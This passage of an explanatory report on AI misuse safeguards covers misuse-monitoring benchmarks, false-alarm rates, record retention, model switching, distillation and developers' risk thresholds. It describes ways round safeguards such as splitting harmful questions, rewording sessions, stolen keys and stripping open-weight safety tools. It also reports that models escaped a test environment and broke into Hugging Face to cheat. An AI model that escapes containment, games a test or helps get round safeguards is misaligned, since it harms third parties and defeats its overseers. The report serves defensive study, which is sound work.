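A safeguard that judges each request separately can miss a harmful project even if it judges every request correctly. In the procurement case, a monitor would have had to connect the emails to suppliers with the briefings for the director. In the dating network, it would have had to infer the overall purpose of thousands of conversations, when similar conversations on an honest companion app serve a harmless one.

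Stateful monitoring is meant to solve this problem by assessing a series of requests together. The series can be one session with an agent, everything a user has done over several months, or related activity from several accounts. A longer series contains more evidence, but it also contains more ordinary work that can hide the evidence or resemble it.

### A benchmark for covert misuse

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of this problem. It uses a strong model with safeguards that refuses harmful questions, and a weak model that answers anything but knows much less. A simulated attacker uses the weak model and gets help from the strong one by asking it smaller questions that look innocent.

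Misuse uplift here means the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, minus the share the weak model completes alone. For example, a weak model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25% right. With GPT-5's help, the attacker got about 51% right, an uplift of roughly 26 percentage points. When asked the questions directly, GPT-5 refused most of them and answered only 1.3% correctly, but its safeguards didn't recognise the same questions when they were split into parts.

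This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of uplift. It compares one model with another, and no people took part.

To build the questions, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite items from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy as harder and more harmful ones. They started with 4,800 candidates in biology and applied three filters:

- Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
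- A safety-trained version of Claude had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
- Weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts. Only 50 questions remained.

The filters make sense for testing safeguards, since a question that every model answers is no use for this. But they also raise the measured uplift, because they select questions that the weak model fails. The gain could disappear with a stronger downloadable model as the starting point. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help.

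The same method produced 15 cybersecurity questions, and the uplift on these was smaller. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models refusing fewer cyber questions. If a model already answers a question directly, an attacker gains little by dividing it up. This explains only part of the difference, because their definition of uplift compares the attacker with the weak model, not with someone who asks the strong model directly. With 15 questions, chance could also account for some of the difference. The smaller figure doesn't mean that cyber misuse is less of a problem, because a model that answers a harmful question directly has still helped the attacker.

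Brown and colleagues scored defences by how well they ranked harmful material above harmless material, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 when it judged single prompts, and 0.76 after training on similar examples. The researchers then gave the defences up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history. The trained Llama Guard improved only to 0.79, but a larger model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. A record of past requests evidently helps most when the model reading it can work out how the requests fit together.

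Even with the history, only 13% to 19% of the defence's alarms were correct when the researchers set it to catch 90% of harmful cases. The test was hard because the harmless prompts also came from questions close to weapons work. Ordinary users' requests would be easier to tell apart from harmful ones, but there would be far more of them.

### Monitoring a whole session

An agent can do a lot of damage in one session, so an alarm has to come at the right time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 versions of session monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came between when the agent first committed to something harmful and when it completed the harmful goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message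 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the session before anything was wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late to protect the data.

Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones, with a ranking score of 0.95 for projects that a user had split up. But all the monitors timed their alarms poorly on those projects, where the median window for a useful alarm was only 10 messages. A language model wrote the agent's side of these transcripts and simulated its tools, so monitors might do better or worse on real sessions.

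Having a second language model check every step is also slow and expensive. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a much smaller classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally. The researchers are from Reflection AI and tested the probe on the company's own model, Beam. The probe retains information from earlier in the session and can flag misuse partway through a response. It reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor.

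On test sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and wrongly flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recordings of attacks that had already got past Beam's safeguards, the share of all attack attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker in the recordings got no feedback from the probe and so couldn't adapt to it.

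### Why a perfect score can mean little

In biology, *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents software that checks plans for editing human genomes before anyone carries them out. The software applies rules based on factors such as what would be inserted, where in the genome it would go and whether children could inherit the change. It then allows the plan, flags it for review or refuses it.

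A plan that passes these checks may still be part of a larger plan that would fail them. BioFirewall therefore has a second layer, a session monitor that reads the log of earlier plans in the session. One part adds up the size of all the changes, and another checks whether separately submitted pieces belong together. In the scored test, the monitor caught all 120 simulated attack sessions, each made up of plans that passed on their own.

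This experiment clearly demonstrates what session monitoring adds, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar misuse. Ali and colleagues designed 60 of the sessions to test the part of the monitor that adds up sizes and the other 60 to test the part that matches pieces, so every session contained a pattern the monitor checks for. The 97.5% statistical lower bound on its catch rate applies only to more sessions of these two kinds. The result would still be correct if the monitor missed every project that fits neither pattern. The researchers call the experiment a functional check and say that new ways of disguising a project remain an open problem.

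Adding up the steps also works unusually well for genome edits because each edit has a size that can be measured. Supplier emails and flirtatious messages have nothing comparable to add up, so a monitor for procurement or fraud would have to rely much more on judgement.

### Following a user across sessions and accounts

People can also spread a project over many sessions. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three detectors, all using the same language model, on 336 simulated cases. A detector that judged sessions separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that read the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history caught 72.0%. The third, also called Magnet, keeps a list of what each user has obtained, and it caught 75.0%. About 95% of each detector's alarms were correct.

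For Magnet to work, experts must first break each kind of attack into components. A model then checks which components each session produced and adds them to the user's list. Magnet flags the user when the list contains enough components of any one attack. It uses what the agent produced and ignores the user's explanation.

The method covers only attacks that experts have described in advance, and the test included just two kinds. Magnet's list also never gets shorter, so the more someone uses the service, the more likely their harmless work is to resemble an attack. For example, a web design agency might produce login pages, email templates and hosting instructions for different clients over a few months, and together these could look like preparation for a phishing campaign.

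Rewording can make cross-session misuse harder to spot. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) reports that two detectors based on language models caught about half as many attacks after another model rewrote the sessions. The samples were small and the rewriting targeted a single judge model, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Another team led by Brown built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. If a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. The table compares this monitor with one that reads each conversation alone.

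| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped in both conditions, and it also helped catch people who tried variations of the same trick from several accounts. But the catch rate was lower when there was more harmless traffic, and harmful conversations on a real service are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred.

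### Why most alarms would be false

When malicious sessions are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are malicious. A monitor catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

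| Invented case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The monitor catches all 10 malicious sessions | 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |
| The monitor wrongly flags only 0.01% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 of the sessions are malicious | 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |

The reviewers' workload changes a lot when the false-alarm rate falls or when misuse is more common in the monitored group, but it barely changes when the catch rate improves.

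The invented rate of 0.1% is close to the best that some real monitors have achieved. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At its strictest setting, it wrongly flagged 0.09% of them. At a looser setting, it wrongly flagged 0.56%, which would mean about 5,600 false alarms in a million sessions. However, on a separate test of 1,000 harmful requests, the stricter setting lowered the share the probe caught from 78.7% to 67.6%.

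Some language models that read whole sessions did not flag any of the 3,217 sessions. That result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million sessions. A test with a few thousand sessions is therefore too small to show that a monitor is accurate enough for a large service. The cross-account monitor's lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 1.47%, would produce about 14,700 false alarms per million conversations.

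### What the numbers mean for human review

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to review, reviewers in the original example would need about 250 hours to find nine malicious sessions. Reviewers who have dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may also start to dismiss real ones.

A second automated check could reduce the number of alarms to review. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 95% of the false ones, reviewers would have about 8 real cases among 58 alarms. That is manageable, but the calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. Both would probably wrongly flag a hired security tester, for example.

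Companies also have to decide what to do about a flagged account before a person reviews it. Banning every flagged account automatically would cut off up to a thousand honest users to stop nine malicious sessions. If companies wait for a reviewer, an agent may finish the job before they act. A temporary pause or a request for identification seems a better first response, because an honest user can recover from it quickly.

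A heavy user who runs 500 sessions a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, would still have about a 39% chance of at least one interruption that year. The chance would be much higher for people whose work resembles misuse.

Reviewers can find more misuse per hour by concentrating on groups where they expect it, as Anthropic did when it searched for activity linked to adversarial state institutions. But innocent people in those groups then get much closer scrutiny than everyone else. How many false alarms are worth reviewing also depends on the possible harm. A thousand reviews could be well worth it to stop work on a pandemic virus, but not to stop one small scam.

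### How long should companies keep records?

Stateful monitoring works only on records a company still has. One of the extortion operations collected its sign-in tokens in about 34 hours, so a week of records would have covered that stage. But the researcher who planned work on a virus with pandemic potential used Claude for several weeks. Keeping records long enough to cover many cyberattacks may therefore not be enough for biology, where the worst outcomes are more severe.

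But long records also create risks. People tell AI models about illnesses and legal disputes, and companies give agents access to their customers' files. Thieves could steal these records, and a government could demand to know which users had helped plan a protest. A hospital or law firm may refuse to use any service that stores confidential material. If the AI company agrees to delete everything immediately, it gives up most stateful monitoring of that customer.

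Under the GDPR, companies may keep personal data only as long as they need it for a legitimate purpose. Preventing misuse can be such a purpose, but the law sets no specific number of days for keeping records.

A company can keep a record like Magnet's list of components instead of the full conversation. The list reveals less and takes up little space. However, investigators can't check an alarm without a record of what the user did, and users need the same record to appeal. A note that someone has obtained part of a weapon is also sensitive, especially if it's wrong.

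Linking accounts raises similar problems. The 2025 benchmark assumes that a company can connect all of one person's requests. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that people can use several accounts, and suggest stricter identity or payment checks to make this harder. Isak and Dressman leave linking by payment method, device or internet address to future work. These clues can wrongly link different people, since students in the same building may share an internet address and families often share a bank card. Combining their histories could make several harmless projects look like one harmful project.

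Even correct links between accounts can expose innocent activity. Most of the accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team contained only ordinary freelance work, so investigators presumably had to look at material belonging to clients unconnected with drones.

One compromise is to delete most records quickly, keep flagged ones for longer, and let staff read a conversation only after an alarm. This protects most users' privacy, but it would miss slow projects whose early steps looked harmless, and those projects most need stateful monitoring. The case for keeping records for longer is strongest in trusted-access programmes, where users receive the most dangerous capabilities and can agree to the record-keeping in advance. It is much weaker for ordinary chat accounts, because a company would have to store millions of people's conversations to find a handful of harmful projects,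 and it would still have records only of work done on its own service.

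## What happens to safeguards when users can switch models?

An AI company can refuse a request, investigate an account and ban its owner, but it can't stop that person from using another model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that will help them. A ban is therefore most useful when the alternatives are much worse than the model the user lost.

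### Three ways around a company's safeguards

People can reach the same model through resold or stolen access, go to a company with looser rules, or run an open-weight model themselves. The table shows which safeguards usually remain.

| Route | Refusals and classifiers | Identity checks and regional blocks | Monitoring and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resold or stolen access | Still apply, because requests reach the same model | Mostly fail, because they check the account holder | Partly work, but the activity appears under someone else's name |
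| Another company's model | Depend on the new company | Depend on the new company | The original company sees nothing |
| Open-weight model on a private machine | The user can remove them | None | None |

Some resold access comes from theft. Software connects to an AI company's models with a key, a string of characters that works like a password and identifies the account to bill. A criminal who steals a key can sell it, or run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. According to Anthropic, the French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Another attacker went after about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got in. The keys in these cases came from Anthropic's customers, not from its own systems.

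Resellers can also cheat their customers. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Others save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data.

Switching to another company's model is simpler, and safeguards differ a lot between companies. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five AI models failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. A failed test doesn't show how much a model would help a terrorist, because a weak model may comply with a request but give poor information.

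Open-weight models give their developers the least control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model but can't recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one. Users can switch off any safety tools that run alongside the model and change its behaviour with further training. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, concludes that people can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model.

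Some open models have few safeguards to remove. When the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Large models need expensive hardware, so many people who use open-weight models rent it from a hosting company. That company can check its customers and watch for misuse, much as Anthropic does. A user who owns suitable hardware avoids even these safeguards.

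### Where blocked users went

In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the company's safeguards reduced the help available to a researcher planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. The researcher ended up using two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates provided mostly clerical help. The biology cases also include a group of users who may have lost very little help because of the safeguards.

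The developer of the platform that served dozens of life scientists set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and later tested it to make sure these requests never reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this. The scientists didn't have to find another model themselves and may not have noticed the switch. Anthropic did not report how good the competitor's answers were, so it isn't clear how much help the scientists lost.

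Zhipu's staff chose models partly by the strength of their safeguards. They wanted to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable, but its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic had therefore protected its stronger model partly by diverting Zhipu's staff to an older one that it still sold.

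These cases are good evidence that safeguards change what people do, but much weaker evidence about how much help people get after a refusal, because Anthropic can't see what they do on other companies' services. The virus researcher could have been asking a competitor's model the same questions all along.

Companies can follow some of these moves by sharing information. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan influence operation, for example, concerned someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier misuse. But sharing doesn't always stop people for long. Anthropic told other AI companies about the biology platform, yet the platform was soon using Claude again.

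### Copying a model without its safeguards

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company secretly collects answers from another company's model on an industrial scale without permission.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has disrupted campaigns that it attributes to seven Chinese AI developers. Alibaba ran the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic counted more than 23 million from Moonshot in the same months and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another set.

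Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, asked what looked like Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, but the request went to Claude. So people who think they have stopped using an American company's model may still be using it.

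According to Anthropic, a distilled model, or "student", which is trained on the answers of another model, the "teacher", can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The student learns to imitate the reasoning in those answers, and reasoning that works on one kind of problem often works on others. Anthropic found in experiments that distillation could help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contained little about either subject. Safety classifiers and account checks are separate from the teacher model, so the student can't learn them from the teacher's answers. The student could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep those examples.

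The claim about safeguards is convincing, since an identity check can't pass from one company's service to another's model. The claim about dangerous abilities is harder to assess, because Anthropic did not say how large the effect was, and it competes with the companies it accuses. A distilled model also doesn't have to be unsafe, because its developer could add new safeguards, as every developer has to do for a model it trains from scratch.

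### How far behind are open-weight models?

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an overall measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI. The gap is probably somewhat longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* at four to seven.

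| Estimate | Ability measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models appear to have caught up somewhat. Epoch AI's later estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations used different tests.

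A model several months behind the best ones can still be very capable. If the length of task that the best models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent results suggest, a model six to seven months behind could finish tasks about a quarter to a third as long. When the best closed models can do a week's work, a model that far behind could do ten to thirteen hours' worth. This is a rough guide, since METR's tasks aren't cyberattacks.

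### Why a general gap can mislead

A general benchmark averages many abilities, and an open model can be close to the best models in one ability and far behind in another. In Anthropic's drone tests, Kimi K3 did far worse than Claude Opus 5. But in Anthropic's surveillance tests, Kimi K3 linked social media accounts about as well as the leading models, except on the hard tasks.

The gap between open-weight and closed models was unusually small on one biology test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the test, which OpenAI ran to measure practical laboratory knowledge before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The best models were all within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the closed model's other advantages made little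 difference on this test.

The gap between open and closed models can also be smaller in practice than on benchmarks. Evaluators usually measure what a closed model can do, sometimes with its safeguards off, but an attacker is limited to the requests it doesn't refuse. If the best closed model refuses an attacker's requests, a weaker open model that answers everything might be more useful to them.

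### What a delay is worth to defenders

In cybersecurity, if open models take six or seven months to catch up, defenders have that long to find and fix flaws with a stronger model than attackers can download. For example, the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have expected open models to match it in about October or November. But finding flaws doesn't help until somebody fixes them, and open-source maintainers struggled to keep up with Anthropic's reports. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new types of attack.

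The delay does not help against attacks that open models can already carry out. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Zhipu had tried to distil American models' hacking skills shortly before releasing GLM 5.3, but nobody has shown how much that contributed. Software makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

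In biology, a delay of a few months before open models match closed ones could give DNA suppliers time to update their screening software, and let governments learn from tests of closed models what open ones will soon be able to do. That is usually far too little time to develop a vaccine and vaccinate a population. In chemistry, the delay gives suppliers time to tighten checks on particular ingredients, but changes to international controls will often take longer.

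For conventional weapons, the drone results suggest that the delay may be longer for some difficult engineering tasks. However, the delay doesn't affect software that someone has already built with a closed model, such as the Yemeni group's simulation tools.

In fraud, influence operations and surveillance, a delay helps very little because older models are often good enough. The small models in the university phishing study persuaded some people to click, and Mali's intelligence service already runs its surveillance platform with a local model. Banks and social media platforms already face the problem, so they can't postpone their response until they see what the next open model will do.

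### Which mistakes could enable an attack?

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work backwards to the causes. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), Casper and colleagues use this method to examine how mistakes by AI developers, by the distributors who supply models to users, and by governments could each contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. They make nine predictions specific enough to be proved false.

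*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. Casper, interviewed in the paper, expects the first very large one to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

Mistakes could happen at each of the three points. A developer might release an open-weight model without testing how easily users could remove its safeguards, and then be unable to withdraw it. A distributor might host a modified model without checking what its customers do with it. The Combating Terrorism Center article recommends testing before release and obligations for hosting companies. A government might rely on AI companies to prevent attacks and neglect DNA screening or basic cybersecurity. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) assigns governments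 responsibility for both investing in society's resilience and regulating how people use models.

Casper's prediction is plausible, since attackers have good reason to choose the model with the weakest safeguards. But it would be hard to disprove unless someone defines "poorly safeguarded" in advance, because almost any safeguards would look poor after an attack. A clear counterexample would be an attacker who passed the checks of a strict trusted-access programme and misused the most capable model directly.

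Some terrorism researchers expect less dramatic effects. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically, especially for propaganda and recruitment, and that the effects will build gradually. Another Combating Terrorism Center article argues that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions. That history is a good reason to doubt that many groups will attempt a biological weapon, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will use AI, because a downloadable model is becoming cheap and reliable too.

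### The case for open models

Open models also help defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint statement in which Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to new threats. The companies also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. The leading developers of closed models did not sign at first. Both sides have a commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and closed-model companies compete with those models.

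An organisation that runs its own model doesn't depend on a company's approval process or lose access when the company changes its rules. It can also adapt the model to its needs. A hospital investigating a break-in can keep patients' records on its own computers. Outside researchers can also study the model's internal workings. Misuse detectors such as the probe for Beam need this access because they read a model's internal computations.

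Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it is no longer possible to limit strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users, so organisations have to prepare for attackers who have these abilities. This is largely true of abilities that open models already have, but a six-month delay still matters for abilities they lack.

The benefits of releasing a model openly are greatest in cybersecurity, where thousands of organisations have to defend themselves and can often fix the flaws an attacker might exploit. The case for release is weaker in biology, because most defenders there need vaccines, screening and laboratories more than an unrestricted model, and a dangerous release cannot be undone. A developer could reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but withhold one that is equally good at designing viruses. If a single model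 can do both, the developer has to decide whether the help to network defenders justifies the biological risk.

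## How do developers and governments decide how much risk is acceptable?

Most published methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable follow similar steps. The developer works out who might misuse the model and how, tests whether the model could help them, estimates how much danger it would add, and builds safeguards. It then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. Evidence can inform every step, but the final decision is a judgement that the developer usually makes alone.

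### From threat model to release

The most detailed public account of these steps is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote this voluntary guidance mainly for companies that train models. It released the second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidelines. But the project was still active in August 2025, according to a note Werner added in March 2026 to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024).

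Suppose a company is about to train a new agent and worries that extortion gangs could use it against hospitals. It starts with what NIST calls a threat profile, which describes the attackers, the tasks they would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with and the resulting harm. The company uses evidence from similar models already in use to help guess what the new one will be able to do.

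The company then tests the model on those tasks. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests, which can indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to slower, more realistic ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should try to get the model's best performance and allow for attackers who have more time or money than they do. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a research review from August 2026, counts this testing as a safeguard in itself because the results help set the conditions of release.

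Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In the invented example below, a successful attack would cost $1 billion, so each increase of 0.1 percentage points in its annual probability adds $1 million to the expected annual loss.

| Situation | Chance of an attack in a year | Added loss compared with no AI | Added loss compared with existing AI |
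|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have only existing AI models | 1.5% (1.0% with no AI) | $5 million | None |
| New model, no safeguards | 2.0% | $10 million | $5 million |
| New model, safeguards work as tested | 1.6% | $6 million | $1 million |
| New model, attackers get past some safeguards | 1.8% | $8 million | $3 million |

The residual risk is the $1 million a year that the new model, with working safeguards, adds to the risk from existing AI. NIST recommends a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after a release, and a larger margin where the harm is more severe or less certain. A cautious company might therefore plan for the $3 million in the last row. If that is too much, the company can add safeguards, give access to fewer people or delay the release.

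The choice of baseline can affect whether a release is judged acceptable as much as the test results do. If each new model is compared only with the previous one, three companies in turn could each add $3 million of risk and judge their own release acceptable, even though the total increase is $9 million.

Real assessments rarely produce figures this clear. NIST acknowledges that companies may be unable to match an attacker's time, skills and equipment, that some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical, and that success at one task may reveal little about a related one. Developers mostly describe what a model can help someone do and argue about whether that is too much.

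### How close does AI bring someone to causing harm?

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a way to organise that argument. It compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. The attacker's money, skills, materials, staff and access are the existing rungs, and AI can add more. A particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for that attacker when the ladder is tall enough to reach a gate. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

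How much a model helps can therefore range from almost nothing to a decisive advantage, depending on who uses it. In 2026, researchers used AI models trained on DNA to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 produced working viruses. The work needed experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so CSIS thinks this kind of ability would help a well-equipped laboratory much more than a novice. CSIS cites similar reasoning by Allison and Herzog, who argue that AI could help states develop nuclear weapons if they already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors.

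One impressive test result also settles little, because it may cover only one of the several steps on the ladder. In a study that CSIS cites, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. But writing a plan is only one step, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear effect on finishing the work.

Measuring "distance to harm" is useful because it forces an evaluator to name the attacker and the outcome, but it doesn't set a threshold for how close is too close. It is also an awkward measure in some domains, where attackers were already causing harm before they had capable agents. For the scam compounds in Southeast Asia and Mali's intelligence service, AI changed how many people they could target and at what cost. CSIS does count speed and scale as part of the danger.

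### Which domains have formal thresholds?

Many AI companies turn this kind of reasoning into thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, according to *Second key update* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of an international expert review. The update adds that implementation can be mixed and is hard for outsiders to verify.

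OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company chooses what to track. A risk has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the model to contribute to the harm.
- Tests can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm is severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The outcome is new, in the sense that nobody could have achieved it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
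- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Three categories met all five of OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. All but the last mainly concern misuse. The table compares OpenAI's choices with those in Anthropic's February 2026 policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and the company enforces it with refusals, monitoring and bans.

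| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Thresholds for help with known weapons and with new ones | "High" for helping novices make known weapons; "Critical" for helping experts make new ones, or for doing the whole job | Threshold for substantial help to attackers with limited resources |
| Cyberattacks | No formal threshold; usage policy and access tiers | "High" for removing obstacles to large-scale attacks; "Critical" for new kinds of attack without human help | Threshold for substantial help with high-impact attacks |
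| Influence operations | Usage policy | Usage policy | Threshold for harmful manipulation, if it could cause severe harm |
| Fraud, surveillance, conventional weapons | Usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy |

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, even though the company had no cyber threshold. A threshold is a promise made in advance, and companies can change such promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. When it replaced its framework in April 2025, some experts praised the clearer risk categories and others objected to the changes, Fortune (2025) reports.

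OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before public release of a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has passed one of its thresholds, it requires a written case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues for its own decisions.

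OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best scaffolding available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It relies on biology tests to assess chemical risk too, because it thinks biological threats could be worse. A group of company leaders then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's top management, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the recommendation.

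Competitors' behaviour can also change the standard. If another developer releases a model of similar ability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor. This is sensible marginal-risk reasoning for a single company, but OpenAI's relaxed standard then becomes part of the baseline for everyone else. Comparing biological help with the tools of 2021 is safer in this respect because that baseline is fixed.

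### What the "Critical" rating led to

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can be rated "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can attack hardened targets in new ways. It can also receive that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this threshold "extremely high", and a model reached it less than a year and a half later.

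The rating followed one of that summer's accidental break-ins. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of the work on Astra, which had played no part in the break-in.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It held back one large training run until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating, after Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system.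 Two days later it released Astra to the public but restricted the most advanced cyber abilities. In November it introduced a more specialised model for verified defenders, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

The threshold delayed Astra and led to stronger safeguards, but it didn't prevent the model's release. It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a "Critical" model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical" standard. OpenAI stopped only some work and continued the rest under tighter controls. Its August and September announcements list the new safeguards but don't give a general standard that outsiders could use to assess them. The Hugging Face break-in also makes it difficult to know how much OpenAI would have done because of the rating alone.

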